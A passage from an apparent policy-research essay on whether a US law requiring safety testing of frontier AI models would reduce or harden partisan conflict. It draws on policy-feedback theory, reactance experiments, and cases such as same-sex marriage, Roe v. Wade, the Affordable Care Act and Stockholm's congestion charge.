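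But a testing law would require a new decision for every frontier model, and companies release several a year. Under the MONITOR Act's approval system, each decision could give reporters a deadline, a company worried about the outcome and a leak to cover. If testing still got as much coverage two years after passage as it had before the vote, loss of news value would be doing little to calm the dispute.

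A quiet period may also hide an imbalance. Eric Patashnik and Julian Zelizer, who study what happens to reforms after they pass, point out that supporters often stop putting effort into a reform once they have won it. Companies keep employing lobbyists. The argument over AI testing could go quiet because the law's supporters had stopped working on the issue, and the agency could then loosen its standards with little resistance.

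### Opponents who organise after losing

Countermobilisation is organised opposition that a policy's passage provokes. Patashnik treats it as a kind of policy feedback, because a law that imposes losses gives the losers a reason to organise. Pierson takes an example from the political scientist David Vogel. In the early 1970s, the US Congress passed regulatory laws that covered companies in many industries. Executives who had had little in common discovered a shared interest and founded or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce.

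By that logic, a law that covers a handful of frontier developers should provoke less opposition than one that covers every business using AI. This supports Leicht's warning about broad state bills. But a narrow law could still provoke opposition beyond those developers, because thousands of businesses build products on frontier models and a delayed release would affect them too.

The reaction may also come late. Leah Stokes, who studied American states' clean-energy laws, found that utilities and fossil-fuel companies attacked some laws only after learning what they would cost. She calls the earlier uncertainty the "fog of enactment". A testing law that left the standards to an agency would create the same uncertainty, because developers could not estimate the cost of the tests when Congress passed the law. Serious opposition might begin when the agency published its draft standards, so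 a peaceful first year would be weak evidence that the law had reduced conflict.

Countermobilisation is hard to identify in AI because the industry organised before any federal statute existed. New organisations, or money from businesses that had previously stayed out, would show that a law had provoked opposition, but continued spending by Leading the Future, the main industry network, would not. If no new organisations or donors appeared after the standards had taken effect and companies had begun to pay for tests, the prediction of countermobilisation would have failed.

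Business opposition does not have to become party opposition, because a company that wants weaker tests can ask both Democrats and Republicans for them. The dispute hardens along party lines when one party's leaders take the companies' side.

### Party cues and the promise of repeal

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about which side of an issue the party is on. In Edward Carmines and James Stimson's theory of "issue evolution," leaders take opposing positions first, then activists notice, and voters eventually adopt their party's position or switch parties. Their main case was race. In 1964 a larger share of Republicans than Democrats in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act, but Barry Goldwater, who became the Republican presidential candidate that year, voted against it. Voters came to see the parties as opposed on civil rights, and the views of the parties' supporters moved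 apart. Votes from both parties therefore don't protect a law from partisan conflict if the leaders later divide.

The cue voters took from a testing law would depend on how it passed. If Trump signed it willingly, Republican voters would see their own leader endorse mandatory testing. If Congress overrode his veto, they would see him condemn it, though dozens of Republican members would have voted for it. If Democrats attached it to a defence bill, the cue would be unclear, since Trump could sign the bill and complain about the AI section. Issue evolution predicts that a dispute hardens when party leaders disagree openly and keep doing so, so a testing law would not necessarily harden this one.

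Trump had already sent a clear cue by the autumn of 2026, so a veto fight would give Republicans less new information than it would have in 2023. Researchers could check whether cues caused a wider gap by comparing voters who follow politics closely with those who don't. Attentive voters hear more cues, so they should divide by party first. If the gap grew just as quickly among people who ignore political news, something else would have to explain it.

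A law would still give its opponents something to repeal. Few voters know about a pending bill, and it may never pass, but a candidate can attack a law by name, blame it for a late product and promise to end it. Because the Senate filibuster makes repeal unlikely, the candidate may never have to keep that promise and can make it again in the next campaign. A credible threat of repeal could also affect how ordinary people react to the law, since people tend to resist a restriction more when they might still avoid it (reactance) and to view it more favourably once it seems certain (rationalisation).

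Opponents would also have a replacement ready. Lock-in depends on alternatives coming to seem impractical, and the White House accord could keep a voluntary alternative looking practical. But if two national elections passed after the law took effect and no prominent candidate campaigned for repeal, it would be hard to argue that the law had become a target.

### What voters would notice

Most of these mechanisms can work even if voters gain nothing from the law. Companies can sink money into compliance, agencies can take over decisions, reporters can lose interest and voters can follow party cues whether or not the public sees a benefit. Visible benefits matter when a law is supposed to win over the people it helps so that they defend it against repeal.

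*Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell, 2012) reviews the evidence on this kind of feedback, nearly all of it from social programmes. Recipients are more likely to defend a benefit when it is large, long-lasting, visible and easy to trace to the government, and when they can identify one another. Social Security, the American public pension, has all these features. It gave older people money, free time and a common interest, and they went from the least politically active age group to the most active. When politicians threatened their programmes, they used that strength to resist.

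A testing rule succeeds by preventing accidents. The benefit could be enormous and last as long as the law does, but nobody can name a person whose life the rule saved. Even someone who feels safer can't tell whether the test prevented a disaster or none was coming. The benefit of testing is therefore low in visibility and traceability, the features that let voters connect a benefit to a law.

Campbell's review describes an episode that is a worrying parallel for AI safety legislation. In the late 1980s Congress protected older Americans against catastrophic medical bills by capping what Medicare patients had to pay themselves. It funded the cap with higher premiums and a surtax on the richest 40% of them. Few patients ever faced bills that large, and many of those who owed the surtax already had private cover. They noticed the charge but not the benefit, so they successfully lobbied for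 repeal. In 2003 Congress added a prescription drug benefit to Medicare and funded it mostly from general taxation. More than 80% of older Americans took at least one prescription medicine, so most of them noticed the benefit at once, and a constituency formed to protect it.

A testing law would have benefits similar to those of the catastrophic cover, but its costs would fall on different people. Older Americans were billed for the cover, whereas a few very rich companies would pay for testing, and most voters would notice a late product at worst. Voters are therefore more likely to be indifferent than to revolt. The Family and Medical Leave Act may be a better guide to that outcome. It guarantees 12 weeks of unpaid leave, which few workers can afford to take. The law is still in force three decades later, although, according to Campbell, no constituency emerged to protect or expand it.

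Giving voters what they asked for may not help much either. The welfare reform of 1996 introduced the time limits and work requirements that most Americans wanted. In a study Campbell describes, Joe Soss and Sanford Schram found that public opinion of welfare, its recipients and the Democratic Party did not improve afterward. Many people may not have known what had changed, and loyalties such as partisanship are hard to shift. The Republicans who told pollsters they preferred mandatory testing might likewise give little credit to a law that required it, especially if they first heard of the law from a president who opposed it.

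Congress could make some of the benefits easier to see. Suppose evaluators found that a new model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and the developer fixed the problem before release. A public report on that near miss would be about as visible as a testing rule's success could get. It might not persuade everyone, because the company could dispute the danger and the evaluators might have to withhold the details that would prove it. A disaster involving a model that had passed its tests would attract far more attention than any report. Still, reports on near misses would allow a fair test of the theory. If the agency published several convincing reports and support for testing did not rise in either party, visible benefits would not be enough to build a constituency for the law.

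## Experiments: how people react once a rule is certain or in force

People may respond to a restriction by rationalising it, which makes them care less about the freedom it takes away, or with reactance, which makes them care more. Rationalisation could lead people to accept a law even if nobody noticed a benefit. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the response depends on whether people think the restriction is certain.

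### Certain restrictions and avoidable ones

In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that the law would take effect if most government officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

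Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the group that had read nothing about a law, with a standardised coefficient of 0.26 (zero would mean no effect). Students who thought the law was only likely viewed lower limits less favourably than that group, at −0.18, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects came from frequent drivers, whose coefficients were 0.41 and −0.40. Students who rarely drove showed neither.

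Another possible explanation was that news of a pending vote might suggest that a law is controversial, and therefore perhaps a bad idea. The second experiment addressed this by telling half of its 258 American participants about a ban on phone use while driving in the United States and the other half about the same ban in India. Participants rated how important it was to them to use a phone while driving and how much they would mind having to stop. Those who read that an American ban was certain cared less about using their phones than those who read that an Indian ban was certain. When the ban was only likely, those who read about America cared more than those who read about India. People reacted about as strongly to a small chance that officials would reject the ban as to a reasonable chance.

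Both experiments were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second, so the size of the effects is very uncertain. Laurin later looked for rationalisation around real events in three field studies, described in *Inaugurating Rationalization*. She preregistered one of them, meaning that she recorded her plan before collecting the data. She found that people rationalised each change more in the days just after it happened than in the days just before.

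In the first study, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 San Francisco residents the day before the city's 2014 ban on plastic water bottles and 50 the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favourably, but at least 21 of its members had not answered the first survey, so the groups may have differed from the start. In Ontario, she surveyed 127 smokers two days before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and 121 two days after it. Those surveyed afterwards played down how much they had ever smoked in those places.

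The third study followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In the three days afterwards, people were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about Trump as to have become more negative. The shift appeared even among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and disapproved of how he had handled the inauguration. This is the closest of Laurin's studies to a party dispute, but a rise in average approval doesn't show whether Democrats and Republicans moved closer together.

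The two sets of studies also differ on when attitudes change. The students became more favorable to a speed limit once it was certain, before it applied to anyone, while the field studies found that attitudes shifted when the change took effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would start well after passage, so a poll taken soon after the signing could miss part of any shift in opinion.

### Planned measures and measures already in force

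Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Vienna, provide a larger body of evidence. In *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, they argue that much of the public's anger at a new restriction is temporary. They began with 49,674 responses to European surveys from 2005 and 2006, which asked people to rate their opposition to smoking bans from one to four. Belgium, Scotland and Spain were planning to ban smoking in indoor workplaces at the time of the first survey and had done so by the second.

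Average opposition fell by 6% in Belgium and 17% in Scotland, according to Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*. These are changes in the average rating, not in the share of people opposed, so a 17% fall would take a rating of 2.5 to about 2.1. Opposition did not fall significantly in Spain, where the ban was partial, and the researchers suspect that the exemptions prolonged the dispute. That would fit Laurin's account, but three countries are too few to rule out other differences between them. The surveys also can't show whether people rationalised the bans or changed their minds through experience, since people in Belgium and Scotland had by then worked in smoke-free offices.

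Experiments avoid that problem because no real policy changes. The researchers ran six, all preregistered, with 4,629 participants in total. In the basic design, they told some people that a measure would begin in a year and others that it had begun a year ago. Participants then rated their anger at the government from one to six.

| Participants | Measure described | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 719 in the UK | A 30% tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat | Less anger if already in force, with larger differences for cars and alcohol than for meat |
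| 244 in the UK | Compulsory vaccination | Less anger if already in force, whatever people thought of vaccines in general |
| 809 in Germany | A motorway speed limit | Less anger if already in force, though the difference was smaller than for vaccination |
| 600 in the UK | A ban on commuting by car | Less attention to personal losses if already in force |
| 1,635 in the UK | The same ban, with half asked to write about what they would lose | More resistance among those who wrote about losses |
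| 622 in the UK | The same ban, with half told about its intended benefits | Less resistance among those told about benefits |

Across the experiments, resistance was 16% lower when the measure was already in force. On the six-point scale, that would lower a rating of 4 to about 3.4, so many people who were angry about a plan would still be fairly angry about the law.

The researchers' explanation is that people think mostly about their own losses while a measure is planned, and more about society's gains once it is in place. The last two experiments support this better than a correlation could, because they changed what people were thinking about and resistance changed with it. The comparison between planned and existing measures is open to another explanation, since someone told that a car ban has lasted a year may infer that it works tolerably well, and that inference alone could reduce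 anger. Laurin and colleagues used India to deal with a similar problem. British participants also knew that no such ban existed, so they were imagining how they would feel after a year of it.

The proposed mechanism would have little effect on most voters in the case of AI testing, because they would lose so little. Like the students who rarely drove, they would probably neither turn strongly against the law nor grow to like it. People who rely on the newest models for work might react more strongly, as the frequent drivers did.

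### When a government rule backfires on one side

*When Consumption Regulations Backfire* (Irmak, Murdock and Kanuri, 2020) found a very different pattern from the results so far, none of which separates people by their politics. It compared phone use in cars before and after a law prohibited it. Conservatives used their phones more once the law was in place, and liberals did not. In three laboratory experiments, conservatives were more likely than liberals to use a restricted phone, buy unhealthy food or take a favourable view of e-cigarettes after seeing a government restriction or warning.

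This result fits poorly with the idea that passing a law brings acceptance, especially as Laurin and colleagues had found that people rationalised a phone ban. Enforcement may explain the difference, because Laurin and colleagues count a restriction that is hard to enforce as less than absolute, and drivers can easily break a phone ban. The studies also measured different things. The field evidence in the backfire study concerned behaviour, while Laurin's participants reported attitudes towards a ban they had only read about.

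Either way, a law that leaves liberals unmoved and provokes conservatives widens the gap between them. The AI equivalent of using a phone at the wheel is less clear. A voter can't personally skip a safety test, and a developer that skipped one would face a regulator, so any backlash would have to come through opinions, votes or perhaps a switch to foreign models.

The backfire disappeared when the message came from someone other than the government, or when the government presented it as a notification rather than a warning. This gives some support to the revised FRONTIER Act's use of independent evaluators, because their findings might provoke conservatives less than an order from the Commerce Secretary would. But companies would still use those evaluators because of a federal law, and a president who attacked the law could remind voters of that.

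### AI rules and party endorsement

The most directly relevant experiment would show people the same AI testing rule and vary which party endorsed it. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, though several come close.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned some participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. The statements were invented and carried no party label. In a control group that read none of them, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

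The statements also brought people closer together. Participants who began with a positive view of the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those who began with a negative view responded more to the optimistic one. Support for the more extreme of three petitions fell. Political argument about AI therefore doesn't have to polarise people, at least when they can't tell whose argument it is. In the United States in late 2026, they usually could tell. The study also measured polarisation by support for petitions, not by the distance between parties. It was about jobs and the economy, and voters may react differently to catastrophic risk.

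Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked them to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. The proposals varied randomly in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first, and people on the left and right had similar preferences. This is encouraging for a testing law, but the left-right comparison pooled countries as different as China, Brazil and the United States, so Americans could still be divided. The proposals also had no party sponsors, and the experiment did not vary whether a rule was already in force.

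*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August, won't fill the gap either. Participants reflect on their economic or cultural identity before answering questions about AI, but the trial doesn't include party endorsement.

The remaining evidence of a party cue on AI is observational. In a May 2026 survey, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Axios (2026) suggested that Trump's embrace of the technology might be reassuring his supporters, but also noted that younger people, who lean Democratic, were worried about entry-level jobs. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

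Party loyalty can shape how voters react when a law passes. *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* compared voters' views before and after a government enacted a set of welfare reforms. Support for welfare cuts rose by 17 to 22 points among supporters of most of the governing parties, but only one opposition party's supporters showed a similar rise. Support for welfare expansion grew by 5 to 9 points among the government's voters and mostly fell by similar amounts among the opposition's, which would widen the gap between them by roughly 10 to 18 points. Party cues could explain this pattern, but rationalisation alone can't, because the laws were equally certain for everyone.

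### A law that might not last

Laurin and colleagues define an absolute restriction as complete, certain and permanent. They give a law "in danger of being repealed by its opponents" as an example of a non-absolute restriction. If they are right, an AI testing law under constant threat could provoke resentment that a secure one would not. In their second experiment, even a small chance of escaping the restriction was enough to provoke resentment, so a candidate's promise of repeal could keep resentment going even if repeal were very unlikely.

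The same reasoning applies to a veto fight. Between the veto and the override vote, news reports would present the law as something opponents could still stop. A successful override would make the law more certain, though Trump could keep promising to undo it. A sunset clause may win over hesitant legislators, but it also makes the restriction less than absolute, which could give opponents a reason to keep fighting.

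People may also disagree about how secure the law is. Laurin and colleagues suggest that perceived certainty may matter more than actual certainty. If a Republican leader promised repeal, Republicans might believe it while Democrats dismissed it as campaign talk. Republicans who disliked the law would then have reason to resist it, and Democrats would have reason to come to accept it. The partisan gap over the same law could therefore grow.

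This is an extrapolation, however. Laurin's participants read about votes that had not yet happened, and Granulo's read about measures that were planned or in place, but neither group read about a law in force that might be repealed. People who have lived with a rule for two years may be so used to it that talk of repeal makes little difference. The theory would also be in doubt if opposition to a testing law fell just as fast when repeal looked likely as when it looked impossible.

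Researchers could test the idea by describing one AI testing law as pending, secure or threatened with repeal, and varying which party's leaders supported it. They would need far more people than Laurin had. Suppose about 60% of each party supports the law, and researchers want to compare the partisan gap when the law is secure with the gap when it is threatened. They would need about 3,000 Democrats and Republicans for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two gaps at the usual 5% significance threshold, and about 12,000 for a 5-point difference.

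### Companies and politicians

Even a very large survey experiment would cover only voters. Most of these studies ask people how they feel about limits on their own driving, smoking or spending, but a testing law would restrict a few companies whose lawyers and lobbyists would work on it for years. A company's reasons for accepting a rule, such as that it is cheap to comply with or burdens rivals, have little to do with rationalisation.

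Tobacco shows that companies and the public can react very differently to regulation. *The policy implementation playbook* (2026), a review by researchers at the University of Bath, examined research and news reports on how the tobacco industry behaved after governments had adopted controls. According to the campaign group Génération sans tabac, the review covered several dozen countries and found that implementing the rules became a new source of conflict between companies and regulators. Because the researchers were looking for industry tactics, their review doesn't measure how often companies gave up. But it shows that falling public opposition, of the kind the surveys found in Belgium and Scotland, is poor evidence that an industry has stopped fighting.

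Politicians may adjust even more slowly, since donors and primary voters can give them reason to attack a law they privately no longer mind. None of these experiments included elected officials, so they can't show whether a party would stop campaigning against a law its voters had come to accept.

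## Opinion before and after laws took effect

Studies of real laws can follow opinion for much longer than experiments can, and most of the effects they find are small. Larsen (2019), in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, collected 578 estimates from 65 published studies of how particular policies affected people's political attitudes or participation. More than half of the estimates Larsen could check were not statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% threshold.

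Larsen was able to put 94 of the estimates on a common scale, where they averaged 0.13. If half the people in a survey live under a law and opinion on it is about evenly split, an effect of that size would make support roughly 13 percentage points higher among those who live under the law than among the rest. The average is probably too high, because Larsen left out unpublished work and journals are more likely to publish clear results.

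Effects were larger on participation, such as voting or contacting a politician, than on general political attitudes, such as trust in government. An AI testing law might therefore bring people into politics more than it changes their minds. If most of those people opposed the law, conflict could grow even if the partisan gap stayed the same.

The review provides little evidence about the partisan gap. An average effect of zero could mean that nobody changed their mind, or that Democrats and Republicans moved equally far in opposite directions. Most of the studies also compared different people at a single point in time, which makes it hard to tell what a law changed.

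### Places that pass laws were different already

Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2004 and Mississippi did not, but people in Massachusetts were already more liberal, so a gap in support between the two states in 2010 would be poor evidence of the law's effect. Comparing Massachusetts with its own past avoids that problem but doesn't separate the law's effect from the national trend. Flores and Barclay (2015), in *Trends in Public Support for Marriage for Same-Sex Couples by State*, estimated that support had risen in every state since 2004, by an average of 2.6 points a year. Almost any state law on the subject would therefore have appeared to raise support, whatever its actual effect.

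Researchers can reduce the problem by checking whether opinion changed faster after a law than before it, by following the same people over time in places with and without the law, or by randomly choosing who reads about the law. Same-sex marriage is the best-studied case because researchers have tried all three methods on it.

### Same-sex marriage

Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues (2019), in *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*, used about a million responses to a website that measures people's biases. States legalised same-sex marriage at different times, so the researchers could compare the trend in each state before and after its own date. Bias was already falling or stable before legalisation and then fell at about twice the earlier rate, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay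 bias in U.S*. When the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in June 2015, bias rose immediately in the fifteen states that had not already done so.

This seems to suggest that people accept a rule more readily when their own state makes it, although not all of the 35 other states chose the rule themselves. Barclay and Flores (2017), in *Policy Backlash*, counted only 19 states that had introduced same-sex marriage by January 2014, and noted that federal courts played the decisive role after 2013. Federal judges probably imposed same-sex marriage on many of the next 16 states. The last 15 states may have reacted differently because they were more conservative, regardless of who made the decision. The website's visitors had also chosen to take part, and their biases only indirectly measure what they thought of the law.

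*Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, by Flores and Barclay, tracked the attitudes of the same people around June 2013, when the Supreme Court struck down most of a federal law against recognising same-sex marriages and allowed them to resume in California. Because the study followed individuals, fixed differences between people can't explain the changes it found. Anti-gay attitudes fell most among residents of states that introduced same-sex marriage, and there was little sign of backlash or polarisation. Opinion in those states may still have been changing faster for other reasons.

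Random assignment addresses that objection. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) recruited 2,402 people online and randomly assigned each to read one of four news stories. The stories covered a state court legalising same-sex marriage, a state legislature legalising it, a gay pride parade and, for the control group, gun control. None of the stories produced a backlash, even among evangelical Christians. After the real rulings of June 2013, the researchers surveyed a new sample and again found no meaningful change in support for same-sex marriage, in the strength of people's feelings about it or in their warmth towards gay people.

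These results are good evidence that the public did not revolt immediately, but weaker evidence about a lasting revolt, because the second sample answered within days of the rulings. However, *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that some earlier studies found that support for legal gay relationships fell after Supreme Court decisions, including the 2003 decision that struck down laws against gay sex.

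None of this work measures the partisan gap over the long term, but there is one reason to expect the gap to grow. *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality* used surveys from many countries between 1989 and 2014 and found that partnership laws increased approval of homosexuality only among people who were already generally supportive. A law with that effect would raise average approval while moving supporters and opponents further apart.

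American polls show a more complicated history. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) provides the 2025 figures below, and its *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) provides the others.

| Year | All adults in favour | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71% | 87% | 55% | 32 points |
| 2025 | 68% | 88% | 41% | 47 points |
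| 2026 | 65% | 87% | 37% | 50 points |

Republican support for same-sex marriage was no higher than about 41% in 2016, the year after *Obergefell*, and rose by at least 14 points before it fell. A researcher who stopped in 2022 would have concluded that Republicans were coming to accept the ruling. By 2026, average support was only 6 points lower than in 2022, but the partisan gap had grown by 18 points, exceeding the 47 points that Gallup had called a record.

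The ruling probably did not cause a reversal that began about seven years later. Around the same time as the reversal, the share of Republicans who considered changing one's gender morally acceptable fell, from 22% in 2021 to 5% in 2026. Gallup notes that conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes during this period. Hostility to one cause may have spread to the other. The parties' dispute over data centres could similarly reduce support for AI testing.

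Votes from both parties did not prevent the reversal either. Some Republicans backed the Respect for Marriage Act, a 2022 federal law that protects existing same-sex marriages, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). In 2026 dozens of conservative and religious organisations began a joint campaign against same-sex marriage. Same-sex couples can still marry, and the Supreme Court has rejected a call to overturn *Obergefell*, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows*. This resembles the first hypothetical future for a testing law, in which the rule stays in force while one party's voters turn against it.

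Organised opponents can also win without changing public opinion. Iowa's supreme court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009, and the next year voters removed three of its judges. A study by Rebecca Kreitzer and colleagues found no sign that opinion had turned against same-sex marriage after the ruling, although journalists treated the result as a backlash. Bishin and colleagues examined campaign donations and voting patterns and concluded that organised groups had mobilised people who already disagreed with the court, a kind of conflict that an opinion poll would have missed.

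### Abortion

*Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion, is the most famous example of a legal settlement that supposedly created party conflict. Overall support for abortion rights rose in the year after the ruling, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*. Opinion also changed little in the long run: 49% of Americans favoured access to abortion for poor women in 1972, and 43% did in 2016.

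In 1989 the political scientists Charles Franklin and Liane Kosaki compared surveys from before and after *Roe v. Wade*. Support for abortion on health grounds rose generally, but social and religious groups moved further apart on abortion for other reasons, a division that the average concealed. They attributed this to people discussing a prominent ruling with others like themselves, which makes each group more uniform and moves the groups further apart.

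But those groups were not Republicans and Democrats. In a 1972 Gallup poll, 68% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats agreed that the decision to have an abortion should be left to a woman and her doctor. Republican voters did not become clearly less supportive of abortion rights than Democratic voters until the late 1980s. If *Roe* caused the partisan gap, it did so slowly enough that party leaders had plenty of time to contribute.

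Linda Greenhouse and Reva Siegel, who study the Supreme Court, argue that party conflict over abortion began before Roe v. Wade. The Catholic Church was already organising against state laws that relaxed abortion restrictions. Republican strategists saw an opportunity to win over Catholic Democrats, and Richard Nixon took up the issue before the 1972 election. New York's legislature legalised abortion in 1970 without being forced to by a court. It voted to repeal the law two years later, but the governor vetoed the repeal.

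This history makes *Roe* a poor example of a ruling that politicised a previously uncontroversial issue. The ruling may still have added to the conflict, since a national right gave opponents in every state the same target. The effect of a federal AI law would be similarly hard to isolate, because Trump's attacks on AI safety warnings would predate it.

### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, often called Obamacare, is the clearest American case of a law passed on party lines. No Republican in either chamber voted for the final bill. The Act subsidised private health insurance, extended Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and stopped insurers from refusing people who were already ill.

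KFF, a health research organisation, has polled Americans on the Affordable Care Act since it passed in 2010. For most of the first six years, fewer than half had a favourable view. Favourable views overtook unfavourable ones in 2017, when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency and tried to repeal the law. By 2025 more than six in ten Americans viewed it favourably. Around nine in ten Democrats did, but only about a third of Republicans, so the partisan gap was still well over 50 points after 15 years.

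Support for the law rose while it was under threat of repeal, contrary to the prediction from laboratory studies that people resent a restriction more when they might still escape it. People may have paid more attention to what they could lose, which for millions of them was insurance. A threat to repeal AI testing requirements would put no comparable personal benefit at risk, so it might not rally anyone beyond those who already cared about safety.

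Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler surveyed the same people about the Affordable Care Act from 2010 onwards. By 2014, the share who thought the law had at least some effect on access to insurance or medical care had risen by 19 points, but overall opinion was still split. Among people who disliked the law, the share who wanted repeal had fallen by 9 points, to 72%. Experience with the law had softened some of the opposition, though party loyalty and distrust of government limited the change.

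Partisanship can also affect who uses what a law offers, as Amy Lerman, Meredith Sadin and Samuel Trachtman found in a study of the Affordable Care Act cited by Larsen. People with a lower opinion of the law were less likely to enrol, so comparing enrolled and unenrolled people would exaggerate how much enrolment improved opinion. Following the same people over time, as Jacobs and Mettler did, reduces this problem but can't separate the law's effects from those of seven years of campaigning against it.

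### Charges that people notice

A congestion charge makes drivers pay to enter a busy part of a city. Only about a third of Stockholm residents supported one before the city tried it from January to July 2006. Traffic across the boundary fell by around a fifth during the trial and recovered afterward, which is unusually strong evidence that the charge caused the drop. A narrow majority of the city's voters backed the charge in a referendum that September, it became permanent in 2007, and support later reached about two-thirds.

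Stockholm's parties changed their behaviour too. The centre-right parties had opposed the trial, which the Social Democrats had agreed to under pressure from the Greens. After winning the 2006 election, the centre-right kept the charge and used the revenue for roads, so each side then had something to lose from abolishing it. This is better evidence of reduced partisan conflict than the rise in average support, which could have come mostly from voters on the left.

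The Stockholm evidence comes from one city, however, and the traffic figures do not show why opinion changed. Residents may have enjoyed the quieter roads, a visible benefit that AI testing would lack, or they may have got used to paying.

Rebates did little to increase public support for carbon taxes. Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied Canada and Switzerland, which return much of their carbon charge revenue to the public. In Canada, they surveyed the same people five times, before, during and after the introduction of the national tax and rebate in 2019. Many people in both countries did not know about the rebates or underestimated them.

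The researchers then told randomly chosen people how much they actually received in rebates. This raised support modestly in Switzerland, but in Canada it may have lowered support, especially among Conservative voters. Party identity shaped people's views of the rebates more than accurate knowledge of their own gains did. The experiment casts some doubt on the idea that voters would like a policy if they understood its benefits, and on the hope that reports of near misses would persuade Republicans to value AI testing.

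Support for Stockholm's congestion charge was low at first, so it had more room to grow than support for AI testing, which majorities of both parties already favour.

### Courts, legislatures and distant governments

Defenders of slow reform often argue that people accept the same decision more readily from elected legislators than from judges. Research on this is divided, and the answer depends on whether researchers measure average support or polarisation.

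Fontana and Braman (2012), in *Judicial Backlash or Just Backlash?*, ran the most direct test, an experiment with 2,000 American adults just before the 2010 midterm elections. Some read an article saying that either the Supreme Court or Congress had established a national right to same-sex marriage. Others read the same about a right to carry a concealed gun, and a control group read no article. Average support for the rights did not change detectably, whichever institution had made the decision.

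The researchers had also measured participants' values beforehand. People who favoured equality and collective responsibility moved further from those who favoured hierarchy and individualism after reading about either institution, but the gap grew more when the Court had acted. These groups were defined by values rather than party, though the two overlap. Bishin and colleagues' finding of no backlash is compatible with this result, since they looked for a large negative shift rather than movement in both directions.

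The Court's decision on same-sex marriage also affected people's plans to vote. In the control group, 66% of the hierarchical individualists and 59% of the egalitarians said they were very likely to vote, a difference of 7 points. Among those who read about the Court's decision, the figures were 75% and 48%, a difference of 27 points. Among those who read about an act of Congress, the difference was 13 points, which was not significantly different from the control group's. The losing side seems to have become more motivated and the winning side less so, but losing can't fully explain the pattern. The hierarchical individualists also became more eager to vote, and the egalitarians less eager, on gun rights, where the hierarchical individualists had won.

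Barclay and Flores looked for the same contrast in real decisions, using estimates of opinion in every state from 1992 to 2015. They compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between states, such as how religious they are. Support for same-sex marriage was 1.89 points lower in the year that a state's highest court endorsed same-sex marriage or civil unions, and 5.10 points higher in the year that a legislature did. Support then rose by 1.18 points for each year that same-sex marriage was in force. At that rate, it would recover from a court ruling within two years.

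The 7-point difference between courts and legislatures probably overstates the effect of who decides. Legislators watch public opinion, so they tend to vote for a change when support is already growing, and the campaign for the bill may raise support further. Judges respond to lawsuits, which can arrive whether or not support is growing. The estimate for courts is also only just distinguishable from zero. Support also rose by 0.26 points for each year that a state had a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage. Barclay and Flores interpret that as a reaction against the bans, but support was rising everywhere, which suggests that the model did not completely remove the national trend.

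A vote by elected legislators doesn't guarantee that the public will accept a law. California's voters overturned a court ruling for same-sex marriage in 2008, and a year later Maine's voters overturned a same-sex marriage law that their legislature had passed. The American Prospect observed that the two opposition campaigns used similar arguments and concluded that opponents objected to same-sex marriage itself, whether a court or a legislature had introduced it. New York's attempt to repeal its abortion law supports a similar conclusion.

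In Fontana and Braman's experiment, congressional decisions polarised people, but less than the Court's did. This is somewhat encouraging for a federal testing law, which would come from Congress. However, the experiment used two issues that had divided Americans for years, and many voters have not yet formed a firm view of AI testing.

If Ofosu and colleagues are right about local decisions, people in states without their own AI laws might resist a federal rule that Californians or New Yorkers would accept. But if the last 15 states resisted same-sex marriage only because they were more conservative, the same rule from their own legislatures would have met no less resistance. States with similar politics may make different choices about AI laws before Congress acts, and comparing them could help separate these explanations.

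If Congress made testing compulsory, a developer could challenge the law as unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court might decide the case. A ruling that upheld the law would make it more secure, which, according to Laurin's theory, should help people accept it. But Fontana and Braman's results suggest that the ruling could also divide people more than the vote in Congress did.

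## Legislative records: how long statutes last and who repeals them

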